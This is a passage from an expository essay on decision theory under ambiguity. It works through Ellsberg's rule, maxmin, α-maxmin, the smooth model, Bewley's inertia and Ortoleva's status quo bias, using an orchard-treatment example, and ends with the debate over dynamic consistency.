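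If she then sees a few balls drawn from the urn and her confidence weight rises to ¾, her preferences stay the same, but the gap within each pair shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5, so she would pay less to switch to the bet she prefers. Her preferences are the same for any ρ below 1, because the two bets in each pair have equal best estimates and even slight doubt decides between them.

The best estimates for two frameworks will rarely be equal, so it matters whether ambiguity can do more than break ties. Ellsberg thought it could. Chipman and another economist, Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, held that it could not, which would mean that a dislike of ambiguity never leads anyone to keep a framework with a lower best estimate. Many of the people Ellsberg asked still preferred to bet on red from the known urn when it held 49 red balls and 51 black, though he expected them to switch if the known odds became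 bad enough. His evidence was informal, but the later experiments in which people valued unknown decks well below known ones also suggest that people will give something up for known odds.

### Why the rule favours what people already do

Ellsberg's rule favours options whose expected utility changes little across the reasonable range of probabilities. He observed that these will often be "status quo" strategies, which people already follow.

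The uncertainty in a familiar activity tends to take the form of risk. The adviser does not know whether next spring will be wet, but she knows how often wet springs come and how a drained orchard fares in one. The success of the beetle treatment depends on events that nobody had a reason to record, such as how many beetles survive the winter and how far they fly. Even if she knew that next year would bring many beetles, she might not know what the treatment would do to them.

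Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, calls this last doubt, about what outcome an option would have in a given state, "option uncertainty". She derives a bias towards the status quo from people's aversion to it. Savage's remedy of splitting the state in two would not much help the adviser, who would have to put a probability on each half with no better evidence than before.

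An innovation may look no riskier than current practice on the best estimates, but Ellsberg argued that a person may doubt whether a calculation from those estimates means much. His rule allows her to choose the innovation anyway, but it favours known risks, sometimes strongly enough to preserve a bad strategy. Suppose a familiar treatment is known to succeed only three times in ten, while a new one has a best estimate of success of 0.45 and a reasonable range of 0.10 to 0.80. With ρ at ½, the new treatment scores 0.275 and the familiar one 0.30, so the rule selects the familiar treatment.

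Ellsberg cautioned that confidence in a familiar activity may be self-deceptive, because it may rest on ignoring "some treacherous possibilities". He also thought the rule's conservatism might recommend it to some people and discredit it with others, some of whom might prefer to reverse the rule and stress the more hopeful possibilities. The passage contains no data on how people treat innovations. It combines a consequence of the rule with a general observation about what people usually know, and both need checking in any particular case.

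### Drainage or beetles

The orchard can serve as a test case. Let saving the trees have a utility of 1 and losing them a utility of 0, so that expected utility is just the chance of success. Because the odds for drainage are known, its value is 0.60 whatever ρ is. The beetle framework has a best estimate of 0.70 and a worst reasonable expectation of 0.40, so the value of the beetle treatment is

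$$0.70\rho + 0.40(1-\rho) = 0.40 + 0.30\rho.$$

This is greater than 0.60 only if ρ is greater than ⅔. An adviser with a confidence weight of ½ values the beetle treatment at 0.55 and recommends drainage. If her weight is ¾, she values the treatment at 0.625 and recommends it.

It is hard to say whether a typical person's ρ would be above or below ⅔. The actuaries and students tested by Aydogan and colleagues discounted the unknown deck by about 19 per cent. If they thought any composition was reasonable, the worst reasonable expectation was zero, and the discount implies a ρ of about 0.81 (assuming utility is proportional to money over the sums involved), which favours the beetle treatment. But they may have ruled out decks with fewer than a quarter winning cards, in which case the same discount implies a ρ of only 0.62, which favours drainage. One discount is not enough to determine both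 the confidence weight and the range. An adviser with ten trials behind her estimate may also have more confidence in it than someone guessing at a deck of cards.

More trials would change the answer faster than any argument about ρ. The table below assumes that the treatment keeps saving seven orchards in ten and uses the same kind of 95 per cent interval as before.

| Orchards treated | Orchards saved | Reasonable range | ρ needed for the beetle treatment to win |
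|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.40 to 0.90 | above ⅔ |
| 40 | 28 | 0.55 to 0.82 | above about ⅓ |
| 100 | 70 | 0.60 to 0.78 | any |

After a hundred orchards, the bottom of the range is just above 0.60, and drainage loses even if the adviser considers only the worst reasonable expectation. Her ρ should also have risen by then.

### The argument and its weak points

Ellsberg wrote about strategies, but his reasoning carries over to explanatory frameworks, because a framework supplies the odds for the actions it recommends. Put as an argument for continuing to act on a familiar framework, it runs:

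1. The odds that the familiar framework gives are better known than those the new one gives.
2. The new framework's reasonable range reaches below the familiar framework's value.
3. It is permissible to give the worst reasonable expectation extra weight, beyond what it already has in the best estimate.

Therefore, one may keep the familiar framework even though its best estimate is lower.

The argument has a gap because the third premise allows some extra weight on the worst reasonable expectation but sets no amount, and a little may not be enough. In the orchard, the adviser may stay with drainage only if that expectation gets at least a third of the total weight. An adviser who accepts all three premises but gives it only a tenth should still recommend the beetle treatment.

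The first premise fails if people only think they know the familiar odds, as in Ellsberg's caveat about self-deception. Suppose the best estimate of drainage's success rate next year is still 0.60, but changes in the climate mean it could reasonably be as low as 0.45. The value of drainage is then 0.45 + 0.15ρ, and the beetle treatment has the higher value if ρ is above ⅓, half the previous threshold. If the worst reasonable expectation for drainage is also 0.40, the beetle treatment has the higher value at any ρ above zero. Some doubts apply to old and new strategies alike. Moscati and Zappia describe how Ellsberg's thesis dwelt on military research and development, where planners are uncertain about the future environment, how their programmes will perform and even what the nation's objectives will be. Keeping the current weapons does not remove the uncertainty about the environment or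 the objectives.

Better evidence can defeat the second premise, as it did with the hundred orchards. The premise also depends on what counts as reasonable, which Ellsberg left to the decision maker. With ten orchards, a 90 per cent interval starts at about 0.44, and the beetle treatment needs a ρ above 0.61. A 99 per cent interval starts at about 0.32, which raises the threshold to 0.74. The conventional choice of 95 per cent has no special justification, and an adviser who wanted to keep drainage could always choose a wider interval, so she ought to choose her interval before she sees which treatment it favours.

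The third premise is the most disputed. Ellsberg imagined a defender of Savage's axioms objecting that the best estimate already takes the bad possibilities into account, so extra weight counts them twice. If that is right, ρ should always be 1 and the argument fails. Ellsberg's cautious decision maker replies that she wants an option whose value does not depend on a guess she distrusts. Ellsberg found neither side's case compelling, and he admitted that recent discussions with the economist Thomas Schelling had raised questions for him about his own.

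Even someone who accepts that reply may wonder why only the bad possibilities should get extra weight. The beetle treatment's chance of success could as reasonably be 0.90 as 0.40. Ellsberg came to share this concern. Zappia quotes him as writing in the thesis that a rule he could accept for his own decisions in highly uncertain situations would take account of favourable possibilities too. The thesis therefore proposes a broader rule, which splits the weight left over from the best estimate. A fraction α goes to the best reasonable expectation and the rest to the worst:

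$$\rho \times \text{best estimate} + (1-\rho)\,[\alpha \times \text{best reasonable} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{worst reasonable}]$$

For the beetle treatment, the part in square brackets is 0.40 + 0.50α, which reaches 0.60 when α is 0.4. An adviser who gives the high end of the range at least 40 per cent of the leftover weight should therefore recommend the beetle treatment if she has any confidence in the best estimate. To keep drainage under Ellsberg's later rule, she has to doubt the estimate and also give the low end more than 60 per cent of the leftover weight.

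## Decision rules under which the familiar option wins

Ellsberg presented his rules as formulas. An adviser can use a formula to work out which treatment to recommend, but she cannot see from it what else she commits to by using it. Later theorists supplied axioms that make those commitments explicit.

A theory that permits the usual answers to Ellsberg's urn problems has to weaken either the sure-thing principle or complete ordering. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, contrasts maxmin expected utility, which weakens the sure-thing principle, with the unanimity rule, which keeps that principle but allows pairs of options that a person cannot rank. For the apple adviser, maxmin and its relatives favour the treatment with known odds, whoever is using it, while the unanimity rule, with one addition, favours the treatment already in use, even if nobody knows its odds.

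### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a paper that reached a journal in 1989, start from someone who knows too little about an urn to settle on one set of probabilities. She considers a whole set of models, *C*, and judges each option by its lowest expected utility under any of them:

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} EU_p(f)$$

Drainage has a 0.60 chance of success under every model, so its value is 0.60. The beetle treatment has a value of 0.40, the bottom of its range, so the adviser recommends drainage. The treatment's best estimate of 0.70 and its possible 0.90 don't affect the result. The adviser would choose drainage even over a new treatment with a range of 0.59 to 0.99.

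Maxmin can depart from expected utility when a grower is able to hedge. Suppose there is no danger of frost, the right treatment earns $100,000 and the wrong one nothing, and utility is proportional to money. The chance that the cause is soil rather than beetles could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Under maxmin, draining the orchard and treating it for beetles are each worth $30,000, so the grower is indifferent between them. But she strictly prefers to drain half the orchard and treat the other half, which earns $50,000 whatever the cause.

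Someone who maximises expected utility could not have this pattern of preferences. If draining and treating are equally good, any mixture of them must be as good as either. This follows from the *independence axiom*, which takes the place of the sure-thing principle in the version of the theory that Gilboa and Schmeidler use. It requires that mixing two options with the same third option leave a person's preference between them unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the axiom doesn't account for hedging, because the third option may offset the uncertainty in one of the two but not in the other.

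Gilboa and Schmeidler replace the independence axiom with two weaker conditions. *Certainty-independence* applies the axiom only when the third option is a sure thing. For example, if the grower sells half her orchard at a fixed price, the sale should not change how she treats the rest. *Uncertainty aversion* requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either one. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person who meets these conditions, complete ordering and some standard technical conditions chooses as though she had a utility scale and a set of models and followed the maxmin rule. Her preferences determine the set of models uniquely.

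Because the set comes from her preferences, it need not match the range that the evidence allows. Hill describes a common objection that overlooks this. If an urn could contain any proportion of black balls, the worst-case chance of winning a bet on black is zero. A maxmin chooser who used that whole range would rather bet on black from an urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white ones. Few people are so cautious. Someone whose set runs only from 0.4 to 0.6 would choose the unknown urn over that one, but would still prefer an urn known to be half black.

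Ellsberg's own rule turns out to be maxmin with a narrower set. Take an adviser with a confidence weight of ½, and move each of her models halfway towards the best estimate of 0.70. The range of 0.40 to 0.90 shrinks to 0.55 to 0.80. The lowest value is now 0.55, which is exactly what Ellsberg's rule gave for the beetle treatment. The same step works for any option and any ρ, since

$$\rho\,EU_{p^*}(f) + (1-\rho)\min_{p \in C} EU_p(f) = \min_{p \in C} EU_{\rho p^* + (1-\rho)p}(f),$$

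where *p*\* is the best-estimate model. Ellsberg's rule therefore satisfies all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions, and anyone who accepts his rule has to accept them too.

The equivalence also exposes a weakness in maxmin. If an adviser acts on a range of 0.55 to 0.80, her choices do not show whether she has better evidence than her colleagues or has the same evidence and minds ambiguity less. Hill reports a theorem that makes the problem general: of two maxmin choosers with the same utility scale, the more averse to uncertainty is the one whose set of probabilities contains the other's. This is awkward for public decisions, where one group often supplies the facts and another the values. If plant pathologists report a range that already includes their own caution, growers cannot tell how much more caution to add.

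### Giving weight to the best case

The α-maxmin rule, which Hill traces to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, takes account of both ends of the range:

$$V(f) = \alpha \min_{p \in C} EU_p(f) + (1-\alpha)\max_{p \in C} EU_p(f)$$

Here α is the weight on the worst case. (Ellsberg's thesis used the same letter for the weight on the best case.) The value of the beetle treatment is 0.40α + 0.90(1 − α), or 0.9 − 0.5α, and drainage wins if α is above 0.6. Ellsberg's later rule gives the same threshold when the adviser has no confidence in her best estimate.

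The α-maxmin rule drops the uncertainty aversion condition because people sometimes like unknown odds. In Hill's example, the balls in an urn can be any of ten colours, and people tend to prefer an urn with unknown proportions to one with equal numbers of each colour. Maxmin cannot produce that preference if the unknown urn might contain none of the winning colour, because it values a bet by its worst case, which here is zero. Under α-maxmin, if every composition is possible, the unknown urn is worth 1 − α however many colours there are. The known urn is worth 0.5 with two colours and 0.1 with ten. Anyone with α between 0.5 and 0.9 therefore avoids the unknown urn when there are two colours and chooses it when there are ten.

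The same person can therefore keep a good framework but readily abandon a bad one. With α at 0.7, an adviser values the beetle treatment at 0.55 and keeps drainage. Suppose the familiar treatment for another disease works 10 per cent of the time, and a new one could work anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent of the time. She values the new treatment at 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 0.13, and adopts it. A maxmin adviser would keep the familiar treatment in both cases.

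### The smooth rule

Under maxmin it does not matter how likely the bad model is. The adviser may think there is a 40 per cent chance that the true success rate is 0.40, or a 1 per cent chance, but the treatment is worth 0.40 to her as long as that model remains in her set. The α-maxmin rule has the same defect at both ends of the range. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that takes these probabilities into account. The decision maker attaches a probability μ(*p*) to each model and values an option at

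$$V(f) = \sum_{p} \mu(p)\,\varphi\big(EU_p(f)\big).$$

To apply it, she calculates the option's expected utility under each model, puts each result through an increasing function φ, and averages the results using μ to get the option's score. If φ is a straight line, she maximises expected utility under the average of her models. If φ flattens as it rises, a fall in expected utility under one model lowers the score by more than an equal rise under an equally probable model increases it. This asymmetry is ambiguity aversion, and it has the same mathematical form as risk aversion.

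To try the rule on the orchard, suppose that the adviser considers only two models of the beetle treatment. She gives a probability of 0.6 to a success rate of 0.90 and a probability of 0.4 to a success rate of 0.40, which makes her best estimate 0.70. Let φ(*x*) = −*e*<sup>−*ax*</sup>, where *a* measures her aversion to ambiguity. She keeps drainage if

$$-e^{-0.6a} > -0.6\,e^{-0.9a} - 0.4\,e^{-0.4a}.$$

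Multiplying both sides by −*e*<sup>0.6*a*</sup> turns this into 0.6*e*<sup>−0.3*a*</sup> + 0.4*e*<sup>0.2*a*</sup> > 1, which holds once *a* exceeds about 3.3. For several values of *a*, the next table gives the known chance of success she would consider exactly as good as the beetle treatment.

| Ambiguity aversion (*a*) | Equally good known chance | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.70 | beetle treatment |
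| 1 | 0.67 | beetle treatment |
| 2 | 0.64 | beetle treatment |
| 3.3 | 0.60 | about equal |
| 5 | 0.56 | drainage |
| 10 | 0.49 | drainage |
| 20 | 0.45 | drainage |

As *a* grows, the figure falls towards 0.40, the maxmin value. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that their rule approaches maxmin as ambiguity aversion goes to infinity.

The threshold of 3.3 applies only to this set-up. It assumes utilities from 0 to 1, and on a scale from 0 to 100 it would be 0.033. It also assumes that the adviser puts all her belief at the two ends of the range, which exaggerates her doubt. Seven successes in ten trials fit better with a single hump of belief around 0.70. If she uses a beta distribution with parameters 7 and 3, which has that shape and puts 95 per cent of her belief between 0.40 and about 0.93, *a* has to exceed about 9 before drainage wins. Maxmin and Ellsberg's rule would treat the two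 versions alike, because both have the same best estimate and the same bottom of the range.

The form of φ also matters. If φ is exponential, adding the same amount of utility to both options never changes the choice between them. With other forms, ambiguity aversion can fade as a person becomes better off. Klibanoff and colleagues give an example in which φ is the logarithm. One option has a known expected utility of 0.18, and the other has 0.10 or 0.30 with equal probability. The known option wins, but if both options bring an extra 50 units of expected utility, the ambiguous one wins. A grower with a large secure income might therefore try the beetle treatment when a poorer neighbour with the same beliefs refuses it.

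### Separating beliefs from attitude

Klibanoff and colleagues designed the rule to separate a person's beliefs from her attitude to ambiguity. Her beliefs about the models are represented by μ, and her attitude to ambiguity by φ. The utility scale still represents her attitude to ordinary risk.

Two advisers share the two-model beliefs above, but one has *a* at 2 and the other has *a* at 5. They value the beetle treatment at 0.64 and 0.56, so they recommend different options even though they agree about the evidence. If the trials grow to forty orchards and both advisers narrow their two models to 0.55 and 0.82, with the best estimate still at 0.70, the more cautious adviser values the treatment at 0.66 and changes her recommendation. Only her beliefs have changed, since her *a* is still 5. Under maxmin, better evidence and greater tolerance of ambiguity would both appear as a narrower set.

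The separation requires a way to find out what μ is, so Klibanoff and colleagues imagine bets on which model is right. They assume that a person maximises expected utility both when she bets on a lottery with known odds and when she bets on models, but that she may be more cautious about the models. The function φ captures this difference in caution. In their illustration, a decision maker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain expert is the best informed. She regards this as a far less well-informed guess than a 20 per cent chance in a lottery, so she wants to be more cautious with it.

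She therefore refuses to multiply the two layers of probability. If the apple adviser had done so, she would have got a single probability of 0.70 and recommended the beetle treatment. Her preferences can violate the sure-thing principle only where she is unsure which model is right.

Bets on models are hard to settle because people may never learn a treatment's true success rate. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that people can bet instead on an observable event that would lead them to adopt one of the models. The adviser, for example, could bet on which of two pathologists proves better informed. In 2010 the economist Larry Epstein challenged the theory with thought experiments like Ellsberg's. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that these experiments create no difficulty for the rule or for the separation of ambiguity from attitude. Even if that is right, someone who cannot settle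 on a probability for the treatment's success may find it no easier to settle on μ, the probabilities of the models.

### Bewley's inertia

All the rules so far give each option a number, and the adviser picks the option with the highest. But she may be unable to rank the options, a possibility that Savage set aside. John Maynard Keynes had allowed for similar gaps in his 1921 theory of probability, which Machina and Siniscalchi call the earliest formal statement of beliefs that numerical probabilities cannot represent. Keynes asked whether, when we set out for a walk, we always expect rain to be more likely than not, less likely than not, or as likely as not. He thought that sometimes none of these is true.

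Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, a paper of 1986, applied a similar idea to choices. Bewley dropped the requirement that a person can compare any two options. With several admissible models, she prefers one option to another only if it is better under all of them:

$$f \succ g \quad \text{if and only if} \quad EU_p(f) > EU_p(g) \text{ for every } p \in C$$

Under the unanimity rule, the adviser prefers one option to another only if it is better under every model she considers. Drainage is better under the model that gives the beetle treatment a 0.40 chance, but the beetle treatment is better under the model that gives it 0.90, so she has no preference between them. This differs from indifference, which any small improvement to one option would turn into a preference. If a better spray raised the beetle treatment's range to between 0.45 and 0.95, she still could not rank the two.

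She still has to recommend something, so Bewley added an *inertia* assumption. One option is the status quo, and a person gives it up only for an alternative she prefers. An adviser whose growers already drain their land will therefore tell them to keep draining it. An adviser in the next county with the same ten trials, range and utilities, but who began with the beetle treatment, would tell her growers to keep treating for beetles. She would switch to drainage only if new evidence brought the top of the range below 0.60.

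The unanimity rule compares the two treatments one model at a time, which matters when both are in doubt. Suppose both do worse in wet years. A model of a wet decade gives drainage a 0.45 chance and the beetle treatment 0.50, and a model of a dry decade gives them 0.75 and 0.80. The adviser switches to the beetle treatment because it is ahead under both models. Someone who compared only the two ranges would miss this, because they overlap almost completely. Doubts about the future climate are no reason to stay with drainage if they affect both treatments equally.

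Inertia also ensures that a series of moves never leaves a person worse off under any admissible model, because each move is an improvement under all of them. But she may turn down an excellent prospect because of one admissible model, however improbable, and in that respect Bewley's theory is as strict as maxmin.

### Known odds or the current option

A more recent theorem shows that maxmin and inertia can complete the same incomplete ranking differently. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, call a choice *objectively rational* if the person can convince others that she is right to make it, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince her that she is wrong. They represent objective rationality with the unanimity rule. On the evidence of ten orchards, the adviser cannot prove to a sceptic that either treatment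 is better, so neither recommendation is objectively rational.

She still has to choose, and Gilboa and colleagues add two conditions on her choices. *Consistency* requires her to follow any preference that she can prove. *Caution* requires her to consider an option with known odds at least as good as an uncertain one, unless she can prove that the uncertain one is at least as good. Together with some standard axioms, these conditions yield maxmin with the same set of models. Gilboa and colleagues describe caution as demanding and mention alternatives, such as choosing by a smaller set of models, or a single model, taken from the original set.

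Caution plays the role here that inertia plays in Bewley's theory, and the two agree as long as the current treatment is also the one with known odds. As Ellsberg observed, this is usually the case, so the two reasons for staying are easy to confuse. In the next county, the beetle treatment is current but drainage has the known odds, so caution favours returning to drainage while inertia favours continuing the beetle treatment.

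Maxmin and inertia can also give different recommendations when the familiar framework is less certain than people thought. Suppose a change in the weather leaves drainage with a reasonable range of 0.35 to 0.80. Its worst case is now below the beetle treatment's, so a maxmin adviser switches. An adviser who follows the inertia rule stays with drainage if it still does better under at least one admissible model. An adviser who defends drainage because its odds are known should be willing to give up that defence when they no longer are. If she still recommends drainage, she probably had a different reason for preferring it.

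### Ortoleva's model of status quo bias

Bewley assumed gaps in people's preferences and added inertia to fill them. In *Status quo bias, multiple priors and uncertainty aversion*, Ortoleva (2010) instead assumed a bias towards the status quo and derived the set of models from it.

The theory describes a person by many preference orderings, one for each option she might already hold and one for when she holds nothing. Its central axiom is that holding an option makes it more attractive. If she would switch from drainage to the beetle treatment, or likes the beetle treatment at least as much as drainage when she holds neither, then she strictly prefers the beetle treatment once she holds it. A further axiom limits this effect so that the status quo does not influence the choice between two options that both beat it. In Ortoleva's example, a person whose default dinner is pet food chooses between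 a French and an Italian restaurant as she would without that default.

Ortoleva proves that, under some additional standard conditions, such a person acts as though she had a set of models. She leaves the status quo only for an option that is at least as good under every model and better under some. If several options pass that test, she chooses among them by the rule she would use with no status quo. In Bewley's theory, she may be unable to rank those options, so the theory doesn't determine which one she chooses.

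In the simplest version, her rule for a fresh choice is to maximise expected utility using a single model inside the set. An adviser of this kind, with a best estimate of 0.70, would recommend the beetle treatment to someone planting a first orchard and tell an established grower to keep draining. In another version, she uses maxmin for fresh choices, but with a smaller set of models than she considers when she has a current option to lose. She might judge the beetle treatment by a range of 0.62 to 0.80 when there is no current option, and by the full range of 0.40 to 0.90 when she would have to abandon drainage for it.

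The status quo can also affect the choice when it isn't chosen itself. Suppose a third option combines drainage with a hardier rootstock and has a chance of success between 0.62 and 0.66. With no status quo, the adviser picks the beetle treatment, which has the highest best estimate. If drainage is the status quo, the beetle treatment fails the test because of the 0.40 model, so she adopts the combined option, which passes. Ortoleva graphs a choice with this structure. Similarly, people with this bias will accept repairs to an old explanatory framework while rejecting a replacement with better prospects.

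Ortoleva applies the model to financial markets, and some invented numbers illustrate the effect. A bond costs $95 and pays $100 for certain. A share pays $150 in good times and $50 in bad, and market analysts put the chance of good times at 0.5, so the share also pays $100 on average. The investor is neutral towards risk and agrees with the analysts. But her status quo is to keep her money, and before she gives that up she considers chances of good times as low as 0.4, at which the share pays only $90 on average. She will not buy the share for more than $90, so its expected return has to be at least 11 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for the bond. An economist who ignored the status quo would conclude that she was averse to risk. The status quo affects her choice even though she never leaves her money uninvested.

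The model also connects the bias to ambiguity aversion. Ortoleva proves that if a person's current option has known odds, she becomes strictly more ambiguity averse than she would be with no status quo. If her current option is ambiguous, the effect is mixed, and she may prefer an ambiguous option to a known one that she would otherwise have chosen. This fits the finding in *Ambiguity Seeking as a Result of the Status Quo Bias* (2006) that people kept ambiguous options they already held. Ortoleva also shows that if a person never likes hedging in one case and dislikes it in another, she must be ambiguity averse even with no status quo.

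These theorems describe someone who satisfies the axioms, so they do not establish why any actual adviser stays with drainage. But they show that staying with it is weak evidence of ambiguity aversion, because she might accept unknown odds in a fresh choice and object only to leaving her current option.

The table applies each rule to the original orchard example. These rules all assume that the adviser's set contains the right model. Other rules add a penalty for the possibility that it does not.

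| Rule | What it gives up | Drainage wins if | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective expected utility | nothing | the new treatment's best estimate is below 0.60 | beetle treatment |
| Ellsberg's rule | sure-thing principle | ρ is below ⅔ | depends on ρ |
| Maxmin | sure-thing principle | the new treatment's range reaches below 0.60 | drainage |
| α-maxmin | sure-thing principle and uncertainty aversion | α is above 0.6 | depends on α |
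| Smooth rule, two models | sure-thing principle, where the right model is in doubt | *a* is above about 3.3 | depends on *a* |
| Unanimity with Bewley's inertia | complete ordering | drainage is current and some model puts it ahead | whichever is current |
| Ortoleva's model, simplest version | a single ordering for every status quo | drainage is current and some model puts it ahead | whichever is current, or the beetle treatment if neither is |

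## Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

The third premise of Ellsberg's argument allows a person to give extra weight to the worst reasonable expectation. Anyone who does this by following Ellsberg's rule or maxmin gives up the sure-thing principle. The axioms make this consequence clear, but they cannot settle whether a reasonable person may accept it.

People on both sides of the dispute use much the same test of rationality. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, take theirs from a book by Gilboa and Schmeidler. A choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone analyses it for her without adding new information. Ellsberg relied on a similar test and credited it to Savage, according to Zappia (2016), in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Validation of Normative Propositions*. Savage had changed his answer to a problem posed by the economist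 Maurice Allais after seeing that his first answer broke his own axioms. Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that the respondents who would not change their answers needed to learn the theory. Most theorists of the 1960s accepted this, when nobody had a worked-out alternative.

### Counting the bad cases twice

The two-model version of the orchard example illustrates numerically the double-counting objection that Ellsberg attributed to an imagined advocate of Savage's axioms. The adviser gives a probability of 0.4 to the model in which the beetle treatment succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, which already lowers her best estimate of its chance of success from 0.90 to 0.70. With a confidence weight of ½, Ellsberg's rule values the treatment at 0.55. Someone who maximised expected utility would reach 0.55 only if she gave the bad model a probability of 0.7. The advocate can fairly ask why the adviser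 acts as if that probability were 0.7 when she believes it is 0.4.

She answers that she does not trust the 0.4. Data from ten orchards might support 0.2 or 0.6 almost as well. The extra weight reflects how little evidence she has, which the best estimate does not show.

The advocate can reply that Savage's theory also accounts for thin evidence. An estimate based on ten trials should change a lot when new results come in, but until then it remains the best estimate. Suppose the adviser deals with a hundred different diseases over her career, each with a familiar treatment known to work 60 per cent of the time and a new one that she estimates will work 70 per cent of the time. Some of the new treatments will turn out to be terrible and others excellent. If her estimates are right on average, choosing the new treatments will save about 70 orchards in a hundred, compared with about 60 for the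 familiar ones. If the new treatments save only 55 in a hundred, her estimates are too high and she should lower them. In both cases, she can work with a single set of probabilities.

This seems to me the best argument against the third premise, though it assumes that the adviser can find out how good her estimates are. She can't do that if she is dealing with only one disease and has no record of past forecasts, and she distrusts the estimate partly because she doubts that it is right on average. But she could start keeping a record, and then she would know roughly how large a correction to make.

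### A bet the agent prefers not to look at

Another objection concerns plans. A coin may be biased, and its chance of landing heads could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. For a stake of 50 cents, a correct guess returns $1.10. A maxmin chooser who guesses heads considers the case in which heads has a chance of 0.4, and values the bet at

$$0.4 \times \$1.10 - \$0.50 = -\$0.06.$$

She also values a guess of tails at −6 cents, so she refuses either guess on its own. Simple timidity doesn't explain this, because she would gladly make both guesses at once, paying $1 and collecting $1.10 for certain.

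Now a fair coin chooses her guess. If *p* is the first coin's chance of heads, her chance of guessing correctly is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is ½ whatever *p* is. The bet is worth 5 cents under every model, so she accepts it. Raiffa's coin toss for Urn I works the same way.

Then she looks at the fair coin. If it shows heads, she holds a bet on heads, which she values at −6 cents, so she wants to withdraw. If it shows tails, she holds a bet on tails and also wants to withdraw. She can foresee this, so if she will be free to withdraw, she prefers not to look and would pay almost 5 cents to avoid looking. Yet the fair coin carries no information about the other coin. Looking at it only widens her chance of winning from exactly ½ to a range of 0.4 to 0.6, an effect statisticians call dilation.

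Ellsberg's rule leads to the same reversal if the confidence weight, ρ, is low enough. With a best estimate of ½, the chance of a correct guess counts as 0.4 + 0.1ρ under the rule, and the bet breaks even at about 0.455. Anyone with a ρ below about 0.55 will therefore accept the bet before looking and refuse it afterwards.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein discuss four ways theorists have handled such conflicts and find fault with all of them. Their examples use urns, but the coin illustrates all four ways.

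The chooser might not foresee that she will change her mind. If entry costs 2 cents, she pays it because she expects to come out 3 cents ahead. Then she looks, withdraws, and has lost 2 cents for certain. No one in this debate defends paying to enter and then withdrawing in this way.

If she does foresee the change, she avoids the information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who chose not to look at free data should be embarrassed, especially since she was cautious in the first place because she lacked information.

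She could instead stick to her plan and adjust her beliefs to fit, as Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff have proposed. If the fair coin lands heads, she drops every model in which the other coin's chance of heads is below 0.455, and if it lands tails, she drops every model in which that chance is above 0.545. She then goes through with the bet, but her beliefs about one coin depend on the toss of an unrelated coin.

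Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider developed the fourth approach, which confines the theory to situations in which the conflict cannot arise. They require the set of models to be *rectangular*, which means that combining any of her possible beliefs about what she will learn with any beliefs she might hold afterwards must give a model that is also in the set. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover the other situations too. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) obtains consistent maxmin choices by enlarging the set until it is rectangular, and shows that this can increase the ambiguity a person perceives. For the coins, the enlarged set includes a model in which the other coin's chance of heads is 0.4 whenever the fair coin shows heads and 0.6 whenever it shows tails. The bet is then worth −6 cents from the start. She no longer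 has any reason to avoid looking, but she turns down an even chance of $1.10 for 50 cents.

### Two out of three

The economist Marciano Siniscalchi accepts most of these facts but draws a different conclusion. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, he argues that a theory can have any two of three properties: it allows every attitude to ambiguity, people's choices ignore what can no longer happen, and people carry out their plans. Savage's theory has the last two because it rules out ambiguity aversion. On this view, Al-Najjar and Weinstein have shown only that they would rather give up the first property.

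Siniscalchi also argues that the woman with the blindfold is paying to commit herself, not because she dislikes information. She would not mind looking if she could bind herself in advance to bet as the fair coin directs.

In one of Siniscalchi's examples, information is valuable to an ambiguity-averse woman only if she can bind herself to a plan. The example uses Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. (The colours here are Ellsberg's.) She can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black". Under maxmin she chooses "red or yellow", because its worst-case chance of winning is ⅓ and that of "black" is 0. If she could first learn whether the ball is yellow, and could bind herself to a plan, she would claim the prize on yellow and otherwise bet on black, which gives her a known ⅔ chance of winning. Without a way to bind herself, she will switch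 to red when she hears that the ball is not yellow, because red then has a worst-case chance of ⅓ and black still has 0. That amounts to betting on "red or yellow" again, so the information gains her nothing.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker who throws away his cigarettes is fighting a craving he cannot reason away, whereas a decision rule is something a person made up and can change. Siniscalchi replies that if a person's preferences have survived reflection, a theorist has no grounds for treating them as less real than a craving. That is a fair reply to a charge of incoherence, but the person still loses something by refusing information, and she may reasonably revise her preferences once she learns what she loses.

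Other people can also exploit the reversals. In models of persuasion, a sender chooses what evidence a receiver will see, and earlier work found that senders can gain by making their messages ambiguous. Cheng (2020) proves in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* that when both sides follow maxmin, all of that extra gain comes from the receiver's failure to keep to her original plan.

### Sunk costs

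Keeping to the plan has its own difficulties. In another of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples, a woman faces the same urn with a $10 prize. At the start she can pay $3 to win the prize if the ball is yellow. She then hears whether it is yellow, and if it is not, she bets on red or black. The table shows the maxmin values of her plans, assuming utility is proportional to money.

| Plan | Winning colours | Worst-case value |
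|---|---|---|
| Don't pay, then bet on red | red | $3.33 |
| Don't pay, then bet on black | black | $0.00 |
| Pay $3, then bet on red | red or yellow | $0.33 |
| Pay $3, then bet on black | black or yellow | $3.67 |

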